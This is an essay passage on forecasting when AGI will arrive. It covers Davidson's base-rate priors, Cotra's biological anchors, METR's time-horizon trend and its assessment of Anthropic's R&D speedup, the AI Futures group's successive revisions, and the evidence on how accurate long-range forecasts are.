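Davidson therefore chose a lower chance for the first trial by looking at reference classes. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build, where 11 examples had taken a median of 75 years. Another was technology that transforms work and society, which seems to arrive less than once a century. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the first-trial chance from a class's success rate. If a quarter of hard problems in computer science were solved within 20 years (a figure Davidson made up as an illustration), then 20/(*b* + 20) = 25%, so *b* is 60 and the first-trial chance is 1/61. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

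With 1/300, *b* is 299 and the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. The start date can also change. Davidson tried 1800, for the Industrial Revolution, and 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. The same formula gives these ten-year chances:

| First-trial chance | Counting from 1800 | From 1956 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
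| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.2% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 3.0% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date strongly affects the estimate under Laplace's rule but has little effect when the first-trial probability is low, because the imaginary failures implied by a low probability outnumber the real ones.

The choice of trial matters more. Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research ever done, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so an unusually large share of the trials falls in the near future. For example, suppose that computing power doubled 30 times from 1956 to the end of 2025 and will double another 15 times by the end of 2035. A forecaster using 1/300 per year would have given AGI a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. Spreading that 19% over 30 doublings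 instead of 70 years makes *b* about 128, and the chance for the next ten years becomes 15/(128 + 30 + 15), or 9%. Davidson's own central figures for AGI by 2036, calculated from 2020, were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing power. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% considered plausible.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the central estimate of its yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The failures alone cannot bring the chance of AGI in the next decade down to 1%, so someone who gives that figure must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

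A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson's partial answer was that the formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will need, which one can accept without thinking that each year of research is literally a random trial. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two.

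The more serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that the isolated forecaster does not know how close today's systems are to AGI or how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. In late 2026, AI is proving famous conjectures and writing much of the world's new software, so the omission probably makes those chances too low.

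A 2.6% chance means odds of 10 to 369, so to raise it to 50%, the missing evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 as if it doesn't. Starting from Laplace's 12%, a factor of seven would be enough.

### Anchors from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to use what people knew about the technology to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much computation.

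Cotra estimated the required computation using several comparisons with nature, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the size of the brain or the genome, and all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra then projected the computing budget from three trends: better algorithms, cheaper hardware and a growing willingness to spend. The forecast date is when the budget reaches the required amount.

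If the amount of computation developers could afford grew tenfold every two years, it would take 56 years to cover the 28 powers of ten between the smallest requirement and the largest. Cotra weighted the anchors and got a median of 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because scaling up existing methods alone now seemed more likely to be enough.

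The approach was more careful than Moravec's, but it rested on the same assumption that enough computing power would make general intelligence achievable. Forecasters relied on biology in 2020 because no AI system did enough useful work for anyone to measure progress towards doing all of it. Such systems existed a few years later, and forecasters began measuring them.

### How METR builds its trend

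METR's time horizon is now the most widely used of these measurements. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the central finding was that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people *t* hours and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the estimated chance of success is

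1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, 80% on a 3-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours, and a forecaster who needs reliability should use that number.

METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each step up is a doubling. The points lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR originally estimated seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new data, calculated growth of about tenfold a year since 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning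 (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total spending on computing power.

The top end of the line is much less certain than the bottom. Cotra, who now works at METR, explained why in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its limit is, and METR had only estimated how long people would take on many of the longest tasks. At tenfold growth a year, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

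The kind of task matters at least as much. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research tentatively estimated that public models on March 1, 2026, had a 50% horizon between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy to check. The estimate assumes good software around the model and a budget similar to a person's. Redwood's range is many times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from the same period.

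Models have done less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR included some of these tasks in its November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

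### From a trend to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a required horizon, the arithmetic is easy. The number of doublings still to go is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by the present one. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026 gives these dates, which are worked examples and not anyone's forecast:

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
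|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The AI Futures Model, which Lifland's group released in December 2025, elaborates on this calculation. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster picks the time horizon such a system would need, and the model converts that horizon into a requirement for "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The model then simulates how effective compute grows, including the effect of developers using AI in their own work. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, so repeated runs produce a spread of dates.

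The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In April 2026 the best model's 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one working year, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that constant rate, the 10.4 doublings required would be complete in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, they take under 27 months and end in June 2028. On that assumption the horizon also becomes infinite after 40 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time.

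A system that could do anything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. The line therefore has to turn upwards at some point if AGI is possible. But this follows from how horizons relate to ability, and is no reason to think that ability itself is growing faster. We also can't infer from it whether the line will turn upwards when the horizon is a week or ten years.

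### The revisions up to August 2026

Between *AI 2027* in April 2025 and the new model of December 2025, the group's dates moved later. They have moved earlier three times since:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026, Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026, Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
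| November 2026, AI that can replace human researchers | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave specific reasons for the April change. METR's new task set showed a faster trend, and newly tested models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one. This change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, on the basis of one person's impression of one model.

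By August the group thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the curve bends. The group added two other ways to set the requirement. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

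In a simple version of the uplift method, the forecaster extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the required uplift were 32, as in the median case of the full model, the date would be only four months later, in September 2028.

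The present uplift is harder to estimate. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study published in February. It thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is limited evidence, because the same people chose the inputs and fed them into the same model. They still reported wide uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

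### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the findings. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

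The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

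Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would lower the baseline and make the later pace look more impressive. If the earlier rate was 20% below normal, correcting for that reduces the 1.9 to about 1.5.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This bears on *Over eight months of progress in two*, which had suggested that the Mythos preview belonged to a new and larger tier of models, so the jump in capability might be temporary. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubling, and that people inside Anthropic also disagreed about AI's share of the speedup.

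Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been redacted. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. The missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would want. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

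METR also published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the acceleration that AI had caused. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, the figure they use. Three months earlier, this speedup had a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. METR's ranges allow much smaller and larger values. An overall pace of 1.3 with half of the increase due to AI gives 1.15, and a pace of 3 with 80% due to AI gives 2.6.

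The group kept its existing model but discarded every simulated run that did not match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace human researchers was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. Relying on runs filtered this way is risky. If fewer than one in 25 remains, those runs have unusual settings, and the result depends on parts of the model that its authors had thought unlikely to matter.

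Simpler calculations gave less extreme dates. Extending the recent pace of progress without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speedup reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. These methods draw on much of the same information about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Whether the acceleration will feed on itself matters most for what happens next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure, without having seen the redacted evidence, to the increase in research labour it implies. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, doubling the total to four units requires three from software, so software progress must be about three times as fast. But researchers also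 need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the estimate to perhaps ten.

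In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match striking. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff rated their own productivity by voting with emoji on Slack.

The same reasoning shows how the acceleration could fade. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one require twice as much research labour. If the improved AI supplies three times the labour, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long, and progress speeds up. If it supplies one and a half times the labour, the next doubling takes a third longer. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the first case continues and leads to superintelligence within a year. The material Anthropic redacted includes the evidence on bottlenecks that could help decide between the two cases.

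### Objections to the trends

Critics of the METR chart complain mainly about what people read into it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and investors passing the chart around, implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR was more careful from the beginning, writing in 2025 that AI could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that the link between METR's measurements and real-world impact was unclear.

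Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure was more than 110 times too high by the same measure.

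How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, it equals about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. That would be a serious correction to a forecast of 2027 but a minor one to a forecast of 2045. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If the slower growth continues, the real trend has a longer doubling time and the delay increases every year, though four months is a short period to judge from.

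The acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is therefore easier to apply. Epoch AI warns that tasks which are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR's results on judgement tasks fit that warning, as does its decision to limit its finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. AI research includes plenty of work that is easy to check, such as running an experiment that produces a score, and plenty that takes judgement, such as choosing the next experiment.

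*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. Ten points on a benchmark, or a doubling of the time horizon, may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A statement that AI is improving "exponentially" may therefore describe the scale rather than the AI. This objection is right, and it undermines most claims about the shape of progress, but it matters less for a forecast that stays within one scale. If a working year really is the horizon an Automated Coder needs, the forecaster only has to know when the trend line will reach it, not whether each doubling is an equal gain in ability. The forecaster still needs a reason to expect the line to stay straight, and so far the main reason is that it has been straight in the past.

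The AI Futures group has conceded much of this. In April its members called the METR trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, despite its flaws. By August they preferred coding uplift, which measures help with actual work. Their November forecast barely depends on time horizons and relies heavily on Anthropic's index instead. That index is also built from benchmarks, and according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's models increasingly saturate its tests.

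### When revising a forecast is a fault

A group that changes its date four times in 20 months may still be forecasting well, since a forecaster who never moved while the evidence changed this much would be making a mistake. But forecasters should not expect their estimates to rise or fall on average. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for news that has a one-third probability of raising the chance to 60% and will otherwise lower it to 15%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 30%, which matches the current estimate. If the average were 40%, the forecaster should already be giving the event a 40% chance.

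The expected movement in a forecast is also limited. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability, added up until the question settles, should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. From 30%, this is 0.21. If someone goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again, their total is already 0.27. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this habitually is overreacting to news.

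The AI Futures revisions pass the test of direction reasonably well. The forecast dates moved later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If revisions are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. The August change was also small, and AI Futures said so.

Their August model does less well on confidence. It gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that occurred only three months later, and that outcome concerned the model's central quantity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who updated heavily after METR's assessment must have been wrong beforehand, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The August forecast came before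 that documentation, so the group had not ignored it. Many specialists were also surprised, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

A forecaster in that position should move the date and also widen the range, since this miss shows the model can be badly wrong. The November forecast moved a long way because of one assessment, whose key evidence was hidden and whose main estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. If later measurements put the AI-driven speedup at 1.3, the group should move its date back again, and that revision would be no more of a fault than the others.

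## Why long-range forecasts deserve less trust

A forecaster can revise an estimate correctly every time and still miss by decades if the question is too hard for anyone. People who distrust AGI dates usually give one or more of four reasons: forecasts get worse with distance, nobody has an accepted theory of what general intelligence requires, the forces behind progress can change, and many forecasters have a stake in the answer. Each reason has some merit, but none shows that AGI is far away, and some are much weaker objections to a forecast of 2028 than to one of 2050.

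### Accuracy over decades

The best-known evidence about expert forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's project Expert Political Judgment. Tetlock, a psychologist, asked specialists to put probabilities on political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Each question listed every possible outcome, for example that a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so Tetlock could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gave each outcome an equal chance.

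Experts in the project struggled to beat both specialists from other fields and simple extrapolation of base rates, and their accuracy fell as events got further away. But as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, the project did not show that experts do no better than chance, although people often cite it as proof of this. It also had no results on whether anyone could forecast beyond about five years.

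Tetlock had also put some longer questions to small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022 all these questions had answers:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
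| Specialists' Brier score, all distances | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score, all distances | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Brier score at 25 years | 0.05 (specialists) | 0.15 (both groups) |
| Score at 25 years from knowing the base rate in advance | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists clearly beat other well-educated forecasters, while specialists in border conflicts had no advantage. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If that growth continued for a little more than 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% every time.

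The growth in error overstates the loss of skill, though. Only one of the 42 nuclear events happened within five years, so someone who knew the base rate in advance would have scored about 0.02 over that period, the same as the specialists. At 25 years, the specialists had half the error of someone using only the base rate. Their knowledge of which countries wanted a bomb helped more over the longer period because more events had time to happen.

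Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. It includes only four nuclear specialists from 1988 and eleven from 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The answers were in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of them were zero. The researchers had also deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly. Finally, the scores reflect only one course of events. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years and the others gave 13%, so the specialists look better because no war occurred. If one had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' combined score for 10 and 25 years would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

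The nuclear forecasts lend little support to AGI forecasts, because the forecasters were predicting the spread of a technology that already worked and did not have to predict an invention.

Evidence about technology forecasts is thinner. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that very little can be learned from them. Many are too vague to grade. A forecast from 1964, for example, expected automation to progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which may or may not include a program that is good only at IQ tests. Others are precise but lack a probability or a baseline for comparison. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000. The actual level was close, at about 370, but it had already been about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated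 the rise by roughly a quarter.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up to one of the more transparent evaluations, in which the same researchers graded a new set of long-range forecasts under a plan registered in advance. The results were hard to learn from for many of the same reasons. Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are also hard to judge, because they had no stated probabilities and so nobody can say whether getting 43% right is good. The record of long-range technology forecasting is therefore mostly missing, which is a reason for doubt, but a weaker one than a long record of failure would be.

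The same gap affects superforecasters. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the Tetlock tournament that made them famous, closed within one to six months. Relying on their median AGI forecast of 2047 means assuming that a skill measured over months carries over to decades. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, that superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups' forecasts. That last claim is now too strong, at least for the short run, because in forecasts scored since 2022, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what AI went on to achieve.

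Longer-range forecasts also depend on more intermediate developments. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in one tournament read more like opinion polls than forecasts, because the number of things that must go a certain way grows so quickly. Suppose AGI by some date requires five developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The overall chance is then 33%, but it would be 17% if each development had a 70% chance and 59% if each had a 90% chance. Nobody can reliably tell 70% from 90% for an event fifteen years away. Multiplying the chances this way can also make AGI look too unlikely, since it leaves out every route that skips one of the five developments.

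When Tetlock's forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, they also tended to raise that chance too little for the longer periods. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% in five years implies 19% in ten and 41% in 25. Anyone who gives AGI 10% by 2031 and only 20% by 2051 needs a reason to think the yearly chance will fall.

### The missing theory

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists did better than border specialists because they had better science to work with. Physicists and engineers know what it takes to build a bomb. There is no comparable theory of what it takes to build AGI, so a forecaster who knows the inputs well may still not know when AGI will arrive.

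Sarma's team rate the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate growth in computing power and investment high, the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) medium, and specific dates low. They object to computing power as a signal because it is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

Even if growth in computing power were perfectly predictable, the date of AGI would still depend on what AGI requires. The computing power used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. If it continued to grow at exactly fourfold a year, training runs would be 100 times as large as today's in about 3.3 years and a million times as large in about ten. AGI might need either amount, and if it needed a new idea, the trend could not be used to estimate a date.

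Experts disagree mainly about whether AGI needs a new idea. One side points out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and sees no reason for them to fail at any particular size. The other side thinks current systems lack something essential, such as a model of how the world works or an understanding of cause and effect. Some on this side also argue that these systems could not invent their own successors, because that takes creative leaps they cannot make. This argument is harder to believe after AI solved two Millennium problems in three months, even though a mathematician guided the approach to one of them. But success in a field where a computer can check each step does not prove that scaling is enough for everything else.

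Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the study of intelligence is pre-paradigmatic, Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the argument over how close AGI is. One person could look at a system that beats humans in 80% of fields and conclude that AGI is very close, while another concludes that it is very far, because they disagree about what the other 20% requires.

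The lack of a theory of intelligence most weakens forecasts that convert an input, such as computing power or brain size, into a date for AGI. It matters less for forecasts about measurable work. A company can measure what share of its research tasks AI completes without knowing what intelligence is, and can extrapolate that share for a year or two. The AI Futures group forecasts when AI will be able to replace the researchers at an AI company, which is closer to this second kind of forecast. But forecasters still have to guess how much measured help is equivalent to replacement, and the group's members have changed that guess.

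### Changes in the driving forces

Trends in AI depend on money, chips and data, and on regulators and the public allowing the work. The RAND review assumes that investment and improvement will continue roughly on their current path, but acknowledges that they might not. It lists a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another AI winter. It also cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good human-written public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how well AI-generated text can replace it.

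The scale of investment in AI gives reasons both to expect progress and to doubt it. In 2025 the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in a year on AI infrastructure. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Spending on today's scale is a strong sign that investors expect results, but it also makes progress depend on a few companies and their lenders. These companies may also be spending because they fear a rival will build AGI first, which would make their spending weaker evidence that AGI is near.

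Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that something interrupts the trend. The trend then has an 81% chance of lasting two years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and a 7% chance of lasting 25. Extending the trend from 2026 to 2028 is therefore a reasonable bet, but extending it to 2050 assumes that nothing will interrupt it for 24 years.

An interruption can also speed up progress. If AI takes over enough AI research, years of progress might fit into months. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which could be an early sign of this. But the finding could also mean less than it seems, because, as Sarma's group points out, research may need more and more automation just to keep up its present pace as the easy discoveries run out. The possibility of change is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates, but not a reason to move the whole range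 later.

### Interests, selection and influence

The companies that spend the most on AI also tend to make the boldest claims about it. As Sarma and colleagues note, this makes the evidence circular, because the spending seems to confirm the claims and the claims help to raise the money. They give two examples of companies getting too close to the tests that forecasters rely on:

- OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians found this out only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.
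- Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released.

Forecasters can also mislead themselves. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had worked 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is a reason to be wary of forecasts based on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity.

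Selection can bias forecasts even without self-interest, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The early record suggests that this can move a group's dates by decades. These people also read each other's work. Sarma's team give the general shift towards earlier dates a high rating, partly because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved in the same direction. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If the errors are correlated, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than the team's rating implies.

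By this reasoning, people with a stake in a subject should exaggerate its importance. Tetlock expected nuclear specialists to do this because their careers depend on the danger of nuclear weapons. His forecasters did overestimate the spread of these weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less than the others. When specialists put the chance of proliferation above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else.

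The recent record on AI is similar. Company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, while most people with less at stake expected too little progress. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. The article's predictions for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low. Anyone who had ignored company leaders because of their stake in AI would have made worse forecasts over that period.

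This success in short-range forecasting might not extend to AGI. When a chief executive says what AI will do in six months, the company may already be testing a model that does it. No company can observe AGI this way. When forecasters have a stake in the answer, it is better to ask whether outsiders can check their evidence. Outsiders mostly cannot check METR's redacted findings about Anthropic.

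Independence does not guarantee accuracy either. The RAND review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's faulty comparison of experts with non-experts, ten years after Katja Grace found the error. The review discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the draft, which its authors then checked and revised.

Forecasts can also change the event they describe. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and the industry then planned around the trend. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep pace would fall behind its competitors. A widely believed forecast of AGI could similarly bring it sooner by attracting money and talent, or it could delay it by alarming legislators into slowing the work. Forecasters would struggle to correct for these effects, because they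 work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either.

### What doubt leaves open

Refusing to forecast AGI at all is not a neutral position, because people who refuse still have to make decisions, and those decisions limit what they can consistently believe. Suppose a ministry could spend $20 million on a plan that would save $400 million if AGI arrived before 2031. If the ministry expects the plan to work and cares only about the average cost, rejecting it makes sense only if the chance of AGI by then is below 5%. An official who says the chance is unknowable and rejects the plan is acting as if the chance were small. The official may not have a precise probability in mind, and may have other reasons to say no.

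Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also doesn't support the claim that it will not come soon. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that knowing AGI is decades away would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. Someone who says "I don't see how to do it" may be two years from the answer or fifty. We have no theory that identifies the missing pieces, which undermines confident forecasts of 2070 as well as of 2027.

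A commenter on the essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, but there is a 5% chance of a 1 on the next roll and a 40% chance within ten, so expecting it to take 20 rolls doesn't mean it won't happen soon.

There can still be good reasons to think AGI is unlikely in the next few years. One is a low base rate for inventions of this size, which is how Davidson's method arrives at a few percent per decade. Another would be evidence that a particular obstacle is hard to remove. Anyone who gives either reason is claiming to know something and needs to defend it.

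The most important reply is that a forecast for 2028 made in late 2026 looks only one or two years ahead, so studies of 10-year and 25-year forecasts are weak evidence about its accuracy. Few of the forces behind AI progress are likely to collapse in that time. The difficulty of predicting the distant future is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Lifland's forecast of 2027.

AI can change a lot in two years. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 94% in less than that time, whereas only 12% of Tetlock's nuclear questions turned out "yes" over 25 years. The AI Futures group's August model missed badly when forecasting only three months ahead. The objection to forecasting decades ahead doesn't apply to a short-range AI forecast, but such a forecast can still fail because it relies on an unproven threshold or because too much of its evidence comes from one company.

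### Waiting for an agreed warning

Waiting for a clear sign may not be an alternative to unreliable forecasts. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued in the 2017 essay that no such sign will come.

The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Each student saw the others' calm faces and stayed calm too.

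Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without looking foolish. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects AI progress to produce plenty of warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

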